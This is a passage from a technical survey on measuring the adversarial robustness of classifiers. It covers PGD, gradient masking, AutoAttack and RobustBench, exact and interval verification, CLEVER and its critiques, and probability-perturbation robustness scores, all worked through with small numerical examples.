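PGD relies on the gradient pointing towards a failure. Consider a network with one input and the score s(x) = 1.5 + 2x − 2.5·ReLU(x + 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.5), whose prediction is right as long as the score is positive. At x = 0 the score is 1 and the slope is −0.5, so PGD raises x. With steps of 0.2 it reaches 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 indefinitely, with a score of 0.8 at both points. It misses the failures below x = −0.75 because, as x decreases from 0, the score first rises to 1.1 before falling steeply and turning negative.

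Starting PGD from a random point can make the attack succeed. With an ε of 1, PGD moves left and finds a failure from any start below −0.2. These are 40% of the possible starts, so at least one of five random starts finds a failure about 92% of the time. An evaluator who ran PGD once from x itself would report that the input is safe.

### Gradient masking

A developer can also make PGD fail without making the model much more robust. The linear model with weights (3, 4) and constant −5 gives the input (2, 1) a score of 5, and its r* in L∞ is 0.71. Suppose the developer now rounds each feature to the nearest half before the model uses it. Tiny changes to the input no longer affect the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. It finds no adversarial example, although rounding has raised r* only to 0.75. Lowering both features by slightly more than 0.75 makes them round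 to (1, 0), where the score is −2.

This is gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that it was behind much of the apparent progress at the time. The paper examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed, without proof, that they were robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

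Masking took three forms, and each needed its own countermeasure.

| Cause | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| An operation has no usable derivative | Rounding the input | Run the model as it is, but compute the gradient as if a similar smooth operation had taken its place |
| The model behaves randomly | Resizing each image at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| The model runs an inner loop | Repeatedly "cleaning" the input before classifying it | Rewrite the problem so that the gradient need not pass through the loop |

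In the rounding example, the attacker treats rounding as if it returned its input unchanged. The gradient is then (3, 4) again, and PGD finds the failure.

The new attacks cut accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last. The other two of the nine defences used adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked examples. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy, though for different values of ε, and Athalye and colleagues found no masking in them.

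The audit also produced five warning signs, each a result that should not occur if the gradient attack works properly:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step one.
- An attack without gradients beats one that uses them.
- An attack that can change the input without limit still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising ε brings no more successes.

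Gomes (2022) shows several of these signs in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. One network trained on one-step attacks kept 73% accuracy against a one-step attack but 0% against PGD. A second network, trained the same way with a larger ε, was 71% accurate on clean images, 77% under a one-step attack, and 88.5% when that attack could make changes twice as large. The loss of such networks rises steeply close to the input and then drops again, so a single long step jumps over the peak.

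A model can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) looked at defences that add random noise and objected that researchers had begun to treat the checklist as conclusive. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

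One response was to standardise the attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many failures of PGD to evaluators' use of a fixed step size and, usually, cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers.

Cross-entropy fails when a network is very confident, because its gradient shrinks with the probability that the network gives to the wrong classes. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, that probability is 12%. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the prediction, but it lowers the probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer rounds to zero, so the gradient disappears. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the gap between the top two scores divided by the gap between the first and the third. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, this ratio is 0.5, and multiplying them all by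 100 doesn't change it.

Auto-PGD, a version of PGD, sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks at intervals whether at least three quarters of recent steps raised the loss. If not, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

AutoAttack combines two versions of this attack with two older ones. Each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break, and an input counts as robust if all four fail. The last column of the table shows the largest gap, on any one model, between each attack used alone and the best of the four.

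| Attack | What it needs | How it searches | Worst shortfall (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Gradients | Raises the loss | 89 |
| Auto-PGD, ratio loss | Gradients | Aims at nine wrong classes in turn | Under 12 |
| FAB | Gradients | Looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary | 59 |
| Square Attack | Scores | Tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries | 70 |

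Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models without adjusting it to any of them. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, where its figure was 0.03 percentage points higher. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. For one model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under the full suite.

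Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack need gradients, so only Square Attack would work on a random forest. The resulting figure would come from a much weaker test than the same figure for a neural network.

RobustBench, a public ranking that Croce and colleagues started in 2020, tests models with AutoAttack at a fixed ε. For CIFAR-10 under L∞ this is 8/255, which lets an attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. AutoAttack is unreliable on some models, so the ranking admits only those whose gradients are not generally zero, that give the same output every time, and that do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules mostly hinder gradient attacks without making models much more robust.

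AutoAttack also checks for one of the warning signs, printing a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. This rule was prompted by a network that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make its output jump. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.4%.

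### Attacks tailored to one model

Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The developers had already tested almost all of these defences with attacks adapted to their design. However, many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one.

Their own attacks were usually simpler. They read each defence's paper and code, worked out which component the defence depended on, and wrote a loss function that rose steadily as the input approached a failure. No single attack would have broken all 13 defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

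The maintainers of RobustBench accept that tailored attacks are valuable, but say they take a lot of time and nobody can standardise them. They argue that a fixed suite is accurate enough if the ranking excludes the models on which it fails. The two sides therefore disagree about whether anyone can list those kinds of model in advance.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The RobustBench list of conditions seems incomplete in light of a recent dummy-class defence, which gives each real class a second output. The developer trains the network to label a clean photograph of a cat "cat" and an attacked one "dummy cat", and a final step translates "dummy cat" back to "cat". An attack that only lowers the "cat" score usually raises the "dummy cat" score, so the final prediction is still "cat". The network has ordinary gradients, no randomness and no inner loop, so it appears to meet all three RobustBench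 conditions.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that pushes down both outputs together. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust accuracy of a leading defence of this type fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under DAWA. As Tramèr and colleagues had predicted, an evaluator needed to know how the defence worked to see the problem.

AutoAttack figures still have some use for ordinary networks. Bunzel (July 2026) reviewed the ranking in *VanillaBench* and counted 98 models for CIFAR-10 under L∞, none newer than 2024. The best kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. It uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. The method's developers also tested it on a smaller network with an attack tailored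 to its design. Robust accuracy was 51.56% without the method and at least 53.56% or 55.26% with it, depending on the settings. The tailored attack reduced the gain but did not eliminate it. However, the developers were testing their own defence, as were most of those whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can automate tailored attacks. Each agent gets a defence's paper and code and must produce attacked images that defeat it. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of 51 real implementations. The best agent on the real implementations broke 21%. Those models are now about two years old and current ones are much more capable, so the figures are better read as a lower bound on what agents can do today.

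Other work accepts the idea of a fixed suite but criticizes how evaluators use it. Many still run plain PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% robust accuracy for its training method under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The gap varies between models, so the choice of attack can change their ranking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares a convolutional network with a transformer on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The convolutional network was more accurate under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%). The second margin is only seven images out of 1,000, but the convolutional network lost 6 points between the two tests, while the transformer lost about 3.

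Even results labeled "AutoAttack" can come from different versions of the test. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, and its scores are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. The difference is harmless when every model in a table is tested the same way, but not when a reader compares the scores with RobustBench's.

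A fixed ε can also hide differences between models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared ordinary image models and found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all of them below 10% accuracy, too low to tell them apart. The paper used weaker attacks instead, but a weak attack partly measures how easy a model is to attack with that method. Keeping AutoAttack and reducing ε would have separated the models without this drawback.

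In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) propose reporting robust accuracy as a curve over every ε. To estimate the curve, they run several attacks that search for the smallest harmful change to each input, and keep the smallest one found. Two models' curves can cross, so which model ranks higher can depend on the ε a benchmark uses. When they changed ε, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the CIFAR-10 ranking under L2, and all ten defences in the ImageNet ranking under L∞ moved by at least two.

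They also chose combinations of attacks for a limited number of queries to the model. Under L2, with 4,000 queries, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 models they had not used to choose it, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under L∞, it did so on at most ten. But they judge each attack against the best result from their own pool. If every attack in the pool misses the same weakness, as AutoAttack did with dummy classes, this measure won't reveal it.

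Gradient attacks can also outperform attacks that don't use gradients. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a gradient attack with a random search called Sparse-RS under L0, which limits the number of pixels an attack may change. The random search resists gradient masking because it keeps a change only when the loss improves. But on ImageNet, with a limit of 50 pixels, the gradient attack did better on three of five models, by 9.8 points on one transformer. An evaluator who uses only one of these methods, whichever it is, could overestimate robustness.

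### Exact verification of ReLU networks

For small ReLU networks, an evaluator can calculate r* exactly.

Two units of the one-input network s matter here. One switches on at x = −0.2 and the other at x = 0.5. Within 0.15 of the input x = 0 neither switches, so the network is linear and the closed form applies. Within 0.7 both can switch, which gives three straight pieces. The lowest score on each piece is at one of its ends, so the four candidates are 0.1 at x = −0.7, 1.1 at −0.2, 0.75 at 0.5 and 0.85 at 0.7. All are positive, so the input is safe at an ε of 0.7. Repeating the check for larger ε shows that r* is 0.75, reached at x = −0.75, on the side that PGD never searched.

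For a larger network, the verifier can use the same kind of mixed-integer program that Kantchelian and colleagues used for trees, with a yes-or-no variable only for each unit that could be either on or off within ε. Each of these undecided units doubles the number of possible on-off patterns, so 10 units allow 1,024 patterns and 30 allow more than a billion. Solvers can discard many patterns without examining them, but Croce and colleagues judged that exact methods do not scale to networks of useful size. A smaller ε leaves fewer units undecided, so a network that is easy to verify at a small ε may be impractical to verify at a larger one.

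### Interval bounds

A proof that needs less computation tracks only the range of each unit's value. Given the range of every input, the verifier computes the lowest and highest value of each unit in the first layer, then the next, and so on to the output. If the lowest possible score is still positive, the prediction is safe. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, but the ranges can be far too wide.

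Interval arithmetic can fail to certify a robust prediction because it ignores dependencies between terms. For example, g(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) equals 0.5 for every x. On inputs from −1 to 1, each ReLU term ranges from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, so it bounds the output between 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5 and 0.5 + 1 − 0 = 1.5. If a positive output means "yes", this range covers both labels and the verifier cannot certify the prediction, even though no change to x could flip it.

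An exact verifier would cancel the two terms and return 0.5. Interval arithmetic would also return 0.5 if a developer deleted the terms first. Deleting them would not change the network's behaviour, but it could raise the certified accuracy at an ε of 1 from 0% to 100%. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, so two networks' figures are comparable only if the same verifier produced both. Even then, the network with the higher figure may be easier to verify rather than more robust.

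Lipschitz constants have a similar problem. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the rules for combining them. When one function feeds another, multiplying their constants gives an upper bound, and when two functions are added, adding their constants does. In g, the two ReLU terms contribute 1 each, so the bound is 2, although the true constant is 0. The paper also corrects the usual constant for softmax from 1 to ½ and for the sigmoid function from 1 to ¼. A certificate that uses the old value for a softmax layer may be only half as large as it could be.

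For the network s at x = 0, the methods give the following figures.

| Method | Result | What it says about r* |
|---|---|---|
| PGD started at x = 0, steps of 0.2 | No failure found | Nothing |
| PGD started at x = −0.5, steps of 0.2 | 0.9 | At most 0.9 |
| Exact verification | 0.75 | Equal to 0.75 |
| Steepest true slope, 2 | 1 / 2 | At least 0.5 |
| Interval arithmetic | 1 / 4.5 | At least 0.22 |
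| Slopes of the parts added up, 5.5 | 1 / 5.5 | At least 0.18 |

All the bounds are correct, and the certified ones differ by a factor of almost three on a network with two hidden units.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be close when a developer trains the network for provability. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at an ε of 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.64 percentage points apart. They noted that, for large input changes on CIFAR-10, certified networks were not yet as robust as adversarially trained networks appeared to be under attack. Croce and colleagues warn that certificates often greatly underestimate the robustness of networks that were not trained for certification. Randomised smoothing, another kind of certificate, needs only the model's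 outputs.

### Attention, spiking and quantised networks

Some neural networks do not fully support these methods. Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image models, use self-attention, which replaces each element of the input (a token) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over products of tokens. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that standard dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded.

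An example with two tokens, each a single number, shows that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Let the first token be 0 and the second c, and let the attention weights depend directly on the products of the tokens. The first token's new value is then the average of 0 and c. If the first token rises slightly, its product with c changes too, which shifts weight towards c when c is positive. The new value changes at a rate of ½ + c²/4, which is 0.75 for a c of 1, 25.5 for a c of 10 and 2,500.5 for a c of 100. Softmax on its own has a constant of ½, but the products that go into it can grow without limit, so no constant covers every c.

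A Lipschitz certificate for a transformer must therefore state the range of inputs it covers, and a verifier must compute the Lipschitz constant over that range. Image models have such a range because pixel values are bounded. Gradient attacks do not need this constant, and RobustBench ranks transformers and convolutional networks side by side.

Quantised networks round their inputs or internal values to a few levels. In a spiking network, each unit adds up its input over time and sends a pulse once the total crosses a threshold. Both kinds of network have outputs that change in jumps, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it is for a tree. RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, and Croce and colleagues name quantised inputs as an example.

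An attacker can replace the gradient of the jump with that of a smooth curve, as Athalye and colleagues did with rounding. Developers commonly train spiking networks the same way. The attack's result depends on the curve. With an S-shaped sigmoid curve, a unit that is 1 below its threshold has a substitute gradient of 0.2 if the curve is shallow, 0.0005 if it is ten times steeper, and practically zero if it is a hundred times steeper. A steep curve, which is closer to the real jump, can thus mask the gradient again, while a shallow one gives a usable direction that may be wrong. A spiking network's robust accuracy under PGD is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports which substitutes the attack used. Trying several and keeping the lowest accuracy is safer than relying on the one from training.

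## The case for a score that needs no attack

An attack's result depends on the attack as well as the model. If AutoAttack breaks fewer inputs on one network than on another, the first may be more robust, or it may have weaknesses that AutoAttack misses, as happened with dummy classes. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted a number that depends only on the model. They gave the example of adversarial training, where a network trained on one attack's images may resist that attack but be easy to break with another. Testing it with the first attack therefore gives a biased result.

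Researchers have built such scores in two ways. Some scores use the model's slopes to estimate how far the input can move before the label changes. Others keep the input fixed and calculate how wrong the model's probabilities could be before the label would change.

### Margin divided by slope

CLEVER, the robustness score from Weng and colleagues, starts from the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus another class's score. If the margin at x is g and its Lipschitz constant is L, a change of size d can lower the margin by at most L × d. The margin therefore stays positive while d is below g / L, so the other class cannot become the prediction. The smallest g / L across all the other classes is a lower bound on r*.

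The slope must match the norm used to measure the change. It is the gradient's L1 norm for changes in L∞, its L2 norm for changes in L2, and its largest absolute entry for changes in L1. For the linear example these are 7, 5 and 4, the same divisors that gave the exact r* in each norm.

For other models, the steepest slope anywhere in the input space is usually too large to give a useful bound. Weng and colleagues therefore take L to be the steepest slope within a distance R of x. The argument then covers only changes smaller than R, so the bound is the smaller of g / L and R.

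For the one-input network s from the last section, at x = 0, an R of 0.1 gives a ratio of 2, because the steepest slope within that distance is only 0.5. The bound is still 0.1. An R of 1 includes the network's steepest slope, 2, and gives the bound of 0.5 from the last section. No choice of R gives a bound above 0.5, although r* is 0.75.

### Estimating the steepest slope

So far this is a proof. The difficulty is finding L, since an ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 features and nobody can check every point near it. Weng and colleagues estimate L by sampling:

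1. Pick 1,024 random points within distance R of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at each point, and the norm of that gradient.
3. Keep the largest norm.
4. Repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and use its upper end as the estimate of L.
6. Return the smaller of g / L and R.

The fifth step is meant to correct for steeper slopes that the samples missed. It relies on a theorem from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the largest value in a batch of random draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the batch grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit, and the slopes near x also have one, L. The step therefore fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the sampled maxima to estimate how far L lies beyond them.

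Weng and colleagues tested the fit on each image and could not reject it at the 5% level for 93% to 100% of images, depending on the network and norm. This is only moderate support, because the test compares the overall shape of the distribution with the data, whereas the score uses only the upper end, where there are few or no data.

### What happened on ImageNet

The main experiment used three ImageNet networks and 100 photographs. For each photograph, Weng and colleagues picked a wrong class and compared its CLEVER score with the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong gradient attack that searches for the smallest change needed to reach that class. The table gives their L2 results for a randomly chosen wrong class, with R set to 5.

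| Network | Average attack distance (upper bound) | Average CLEVER score | Images where the score exceeds the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

The errors in the last column are definite, since r* cannot exceed the attack distance. Weng and colleagues note that the two numbers were close in these cases. But the true error rate may be higher, because a better attack might have exposed errors on more images.

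The averages also rank the networks differently. ResNet-50 is the most robust of the three by attack distance but the least robust by CLEVER, by a wide margin. It also ranked last by CLEVER for the other two choices of wrong class (the least likely class and the runner-up), but never last by attack distance. Either the attack did poorly on ResNet-50 or the bound is looser for that network, and the experiment cannot show which.

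Under L∞, the score did not exceed the attack distance on any image, but the best attack distances were between three and ten times the average scores. The gap again has two possible causes.

Weng and colleagues also ran eight smaller networks, and on three of them the average L2 score was higher than the average attack distance for at least one choice of wrong class. The largest gap was on an MNIST network with capped ReLU units, where the score for the least likely class was 3.31 and the attack distance was 2.35. These units have zero slope for inputs below zero or above a cap, so sampled gradients can easily be small, which probably explains some of the excess. Weng and colleagues found that taking more samples improved the estimate for this network.

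CLEVER is also slow. For one image and one wrong class, they timed 500 batches at about 24 minutes on MobileNet and 74 minutes on Inception-v3, using a single graphics card of the time. But they found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

### Goodfellow's counterexample

The score relies on gradients, so anything that masks them should make it inaccurate. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed this by putting a rounding step in front of an ordinary fragile network. Rounding is flat except at its jumps, and a random point lands on a jump with probability zero. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, which makes the estimated slope zero and the ratio infinite, so the score takes its maximum value, R.

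For the linear model that rounds its inputs to the nearest half, r* at (2, 1) is 0.75 in L∞. CLEVER would return 5 with an R of 5, nearly seven times the true value, and 50 with an R of 50.

A function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER does not apply to it. Goodfellow anticipated this objection and replaced each jump with a steep ramp. Suppose the ramps in the linear example take up a tenth of each step. The slope on a ramp is then ten times the original, so the true Lipschitz constant is 70 instead of 7, and the valid bound is 5/70, or about 0.07. If the ramps shrink to a billionth of each step, the function still has a Lipschitz constant, but 512,000 samples would miss every ramp 99.9% of the time, and the score would be 5 again. The score is therefore far below or far above r*, depending on whether a sample hits a ramp. On images with 150,000 features there are many more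 chances to hit one, so the ramps would have to be narrower still for the samples to miss them.

Goodfellow also argued that the condition can never quite hold in practice. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so every function they compute is either constant or changes in tiny jumps. Units with an S-shaped response can also saturate, and the computer then rounds their gradient to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a high score could come from a robust model or a failed measurement. Goodfellow's summary was that CLEVER estimates a bound but does not establish one.

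### The reply, and what it leaves open

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, responded by using an approximate gradient that ignores the rounding step, as Athalye and colleagues had done against rounding defences. With this gradient, the score in the linear example is 5/7, or about 0.71, just under the true r* of 0.75.

They tried this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, with two kinds of input processing that block gradients. One keeps only 3 of the 8 bits for each colour value, and the other compresses the image as a JPEG file. The table shows average L2 scores over 100 images.

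| Wrong class | No processing | Fewer bits | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

Both kinds of processing lowered the score, by 19% to 28%, so a developer could not use them to get a better result. CLEVER's creators also argued that it avoids saturation because it uses the scores before the final softmax. That addresses saturation in the last layer, but Goodfellow's concern applies to saturated units in any layer.

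The method works only if the evaluator has the whole model and knows which step blocks the gradient. Weng and colleagues accept the first condition and describe CLEVER as a tool for network designers. The second is more awkward, because an evaluator who knows about the rounding step could have spotted the problem anyway, and one who doesn't still gets a high score without a warning.

The approximate gradient doesn't restore the bound either. The input (1.76, 0.76) also rounds to (2, 1), so the same rounded model again gives it a score of 5, and CLEVER with the approximate gradient again returns 0.71. But lowering both features by slightly more than 0.51 makes them round to (1, 0), where the score is −2. The true r* is 0.51, and the estimate exceeds it by 40%. The sampled slopes are those of the unrounded model, and the calculation doesn't account for where the input lies relative to the jumps.

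*On Extensions of CLEVER* also offers a sharper bound for smooth networks, which uses the slope at x and the fastest rate at which the slope can change nearby. For the model x₁² + x₂² − 1 at (0.5, 0), this bound is exactly 0.5, the true distance, while the original bound with an R of 0.5 is 0.375. On a small CIFAR-10 network, though, the sharper score was larger than the original on 82% of images for the runner-up class but on only 24% for a random class. The sharper bound also fits fewer models than the original, because it needs a slope that changes smoothly, which excludes ReLU networks.

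### Trees and the type check

Every sampled gradient of a tree model is zero, as with the rounded model, so CLEVER returns R for any tree model on any input. The three-tree ensemble from the section on trees has an r* of 0.4 at (0.4, 0.1), but CLEVER with an R of 5 would return 5. It would also return 5 for a deep forest that an attacker can break with a change of 0.001. CLEVER therefore can't rank tree models against each other, and it would put them at or near the top of any ranking that includes neural networks.

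The approximate gradient does not help much here. Rounding returns nearly its input, so it is reasonable to treat it as changing nothing, but no smooth function is an obvious replacement for a yes-or-no split. Suppose an evaluator replaces tree A, which switches its vote from −1 to +1 when x₁ passes 0.5, with a ramp of width w. The slope is 2/w and the margin is 1, so the score is w/2, which depends only on the evaluator's choice of w. A width of 0.1 gives 0.05 and a width of 1 gives 0.5, while the true r* for tree A at x₁ = 0.4 is 0.1.

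The type check on the CLEVER function in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox prevents the mistake for model classes that never have gradients, such as trees. But it only tests whether the classifier provides a gradient, so the function would accept a neural network with a rounding layer and return R, even if the network's gradient is always zero.

### Fisher-information scores

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (June 2026) measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to the input, without using the margin. A small change δ in the input shifts those probabilities by about ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix and the shift is measured as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The largest eigenvalue of F gives the sensitivity in the worst direction. R_norm is the average of this eigenvalue over a dataset, so lower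 is better, and R_spec is the average of one divided by it, so higher is better.

With two classes, the eigenvalue is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the margin's gradient, where p is the probability of the predicted class. If the linear example is treated as a logistic regression, its score of 5 gives a p of 0.993 and an eigenvalue of 0.166. Doubling all the weights and the constant does not move the boundary, so r* stays the same for every input. But p rises to 0.99995 and the eigenvalue drops to 0.0045, which makes the second model 37 times less sensitive by this measure. CLEVER does not have this flaw, because it divides the margin by the slope, and doubling the weights doubles both.

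The paper compared its scores with others on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The attack columns show success rates, so lower is better in those columns too.

| Network | Sampled gradient norm | R_norm | R_spec | Carlini-Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.93 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 1.99 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 1.35 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
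| VGG16 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

The paper labels the second column "CLEVER" and reports that R_norm puts the models in the same order. However, the figures are the largest of 100 gradient norms sampled near each input, without dividing the margin by them. These norms are only one part of the CLEVER calculation, and they run in the opposite direction, since a high CLEVER score means a robust model. The matching order therefore shows that two measures of gradient size agree on four networks, but not that either agrees with CLEVER.

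R_spec and R_norm disagree about ResNet18 and ViT-B-16, although both are computed from the same eigenvalues. Averages of reciprocals depend heavily on the few inputs with the smallest eigenvalues, which are often the ones where the model is most certain. That would explain the disagreement, and also why VGG16's R_spec is almost 800 times ResNet18's even though PGD still succeeds on 56% of VGG16's inputs. The paper's theoretical analysis, which multiplies bounds for each layer, had ranked VGG16 second worst, but VGG16 came out best on every measure in the table.

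A version of the score for models without gradients needs only output probabilities, which it compares at points a small step apart. In tests on ResNet18, it gave 0.0056 on medical images, where the gradient version gave 5.95, and 0.0032 instead of 0.73 on CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs. Both versions gave the medical images the higher score, but by a factor of about eight with gradients and less than two without them. On a random forest, the small steps would rarely cross a threshold, so R_norm would be close to zero, its best possible value. The forest would look almost perfectly robust for the same reason it would score R on CLEVER.

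### Changing the probabilities instead of the input

Robustness quantification measures how much a classifier's learned probability distribution can be perturbed before the prediction changes, without using gradients. Detavernier and De Bock give two reasons why a classifier may be wrong. Patients with identical test results can have different illnesses, and no model can remove that uncertainty. The learned probabilities may also be off, and estimating by how much is very hard because nobody knows how much a new hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. Robustness quantification doesn't need that estimate. In their experiments with naive Bayes classifiers, it still identified unreliable predictions when training data were scarce or the test data had shifted, while measures of uncertainty became less useful.

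Until recently the method needed a generative model. It also needed discrete features if the perturbation replaced a share of the whole distribution, or a separate calculation for each kind of model if the perturbation changed the internal parameters.

Another drawback of replacing a share of the whole distribution is that the share needed to flip the prediction depends on how rare the features are. If the top two classes have joint probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03, a share of 0.029 is enough. If the same patient had one more unusual but irrelevant test result, the probabilities might be 0.0006 and 0.0003. The odds between the classes would still be two to one, but a share of 0.0003 would flip the prediction.

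### A score for any probabilistic classifier

The score that Lassance and De Bock derived from changes in odds, (p₁ − p₂)/p₁, removes these restrictions. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, it equals 0.5. The first half of the proof shows that no smaller perturbation can flip the prediction. Given the observed features, the model's odds of the top class against the runner-up are p₁ to p₂, here two to one. Any distribution that makes the runner-up at least as likely must lower these odds to one to one or less, a change by a factor of at least two.

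The other half constructs a perturbation of exactly that size. Suppose both classes are equally common overall. The perturbation multiplies every probability involving the top class by 2/3 and every probability involving the runner-up by 4/3. The total is still 1, the joint probabilities 0.06 and 0.03 both become 0.04, and no odds change by more than a factor of two. The distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The rarity of the features cancels out, so the score needs only the model's class probabilities.

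The worst perturbation in this proof changes only how common the two classes are. So a prediction with a robustness of 0.5 could flip at a hospital where the runner-up disease is twice as common, relative to the predicted one, as in the model. The guarantee also covers other kinds of error. If the distance between the real distribution and the model's is within the score, the model's prediction is the best possible. In practice nobody can measure that distance, so the guarantee cannot certify a particular prediction.

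With two classes, p₂ is 1 − p₁ and the formula becomes 2 − 1/p₁, which rises whenever p₁ rises. The score then ranks predictions in the same order as the model's ordinary confidence, and it can rank them differently only when there are three or more classes.

### Testing the scores by discarding predictions

To test such a score, researchers sort the predictions by it, discard the lowest-scoring ones and recompute accuracy on the rest. If the score is informative, accuracy rises as they discard more. Lassance and De Bock did this for random forests, two kinds of boosted trees and generative forests, and accuracy rose for all four. On one dataset the random forest was less accurate than the boosted trees on the full set of predictions but more accurate once about 20% were discarded, so the better choice there depends on how many cases the user can pass to a person.

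They also used the score to choose between models. For each new input, a rule compares the robustness of the two best models' predictions and uses the second-best model only if its prediction is sufficiently more robust. One version of the rule beat the single best model on 11 of 15 datasets, but always by less than 0.2 percentage points. When they corrupted 5% of the labels used for training and validation, that version won on 12, while the best of four established selection methods won on 7. Robustness can be compared across the two models because the rule learns its threshold from validation data, which accounts for any difference in how confident the models tend to be.

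Results from September 2026 suggest how much the overconfidence Lassance and De Bock warn about can matter. Detavernier and De Bock developed scores for naive Bayes classifiers and generative forests (random forests that also model the features) by perturbing the models' internal probabilities in three ways.

For naive Bayes, the worst case lowers the probability of the predicted class and of each observed feature under it, and raises the same probabilities for the rival class. Suppose two classes each have a probability of 0.5, and the one observed feature value has a probability of 0.6 under the predicted class and 0.3 under the other. If each probability may move by up to δ, the prediction can flip once (0.5 − δ)(0.6 − δ) equals (0.5 + δ)(0.3 + δ), which happens at a δ of about 0.079. Other kinds of perturbation give different values for the same prediction.

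| What may change | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Each internal probability, by up to δ (total variation) | 0.079 |
| A share δ of each internal distribution (epsilon-contamination) | 0.136 |
| Each internal distribution, up to a chi-squared divergence of δ, which penalises changes to small probabilities more | 0.026 |
| A share of the whole joint distribution | 0.130 |
| The odds between any two events (Lassance and De Bock's score) | 0.5 |

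As with norms, a reported robustness has to name the perturbation.

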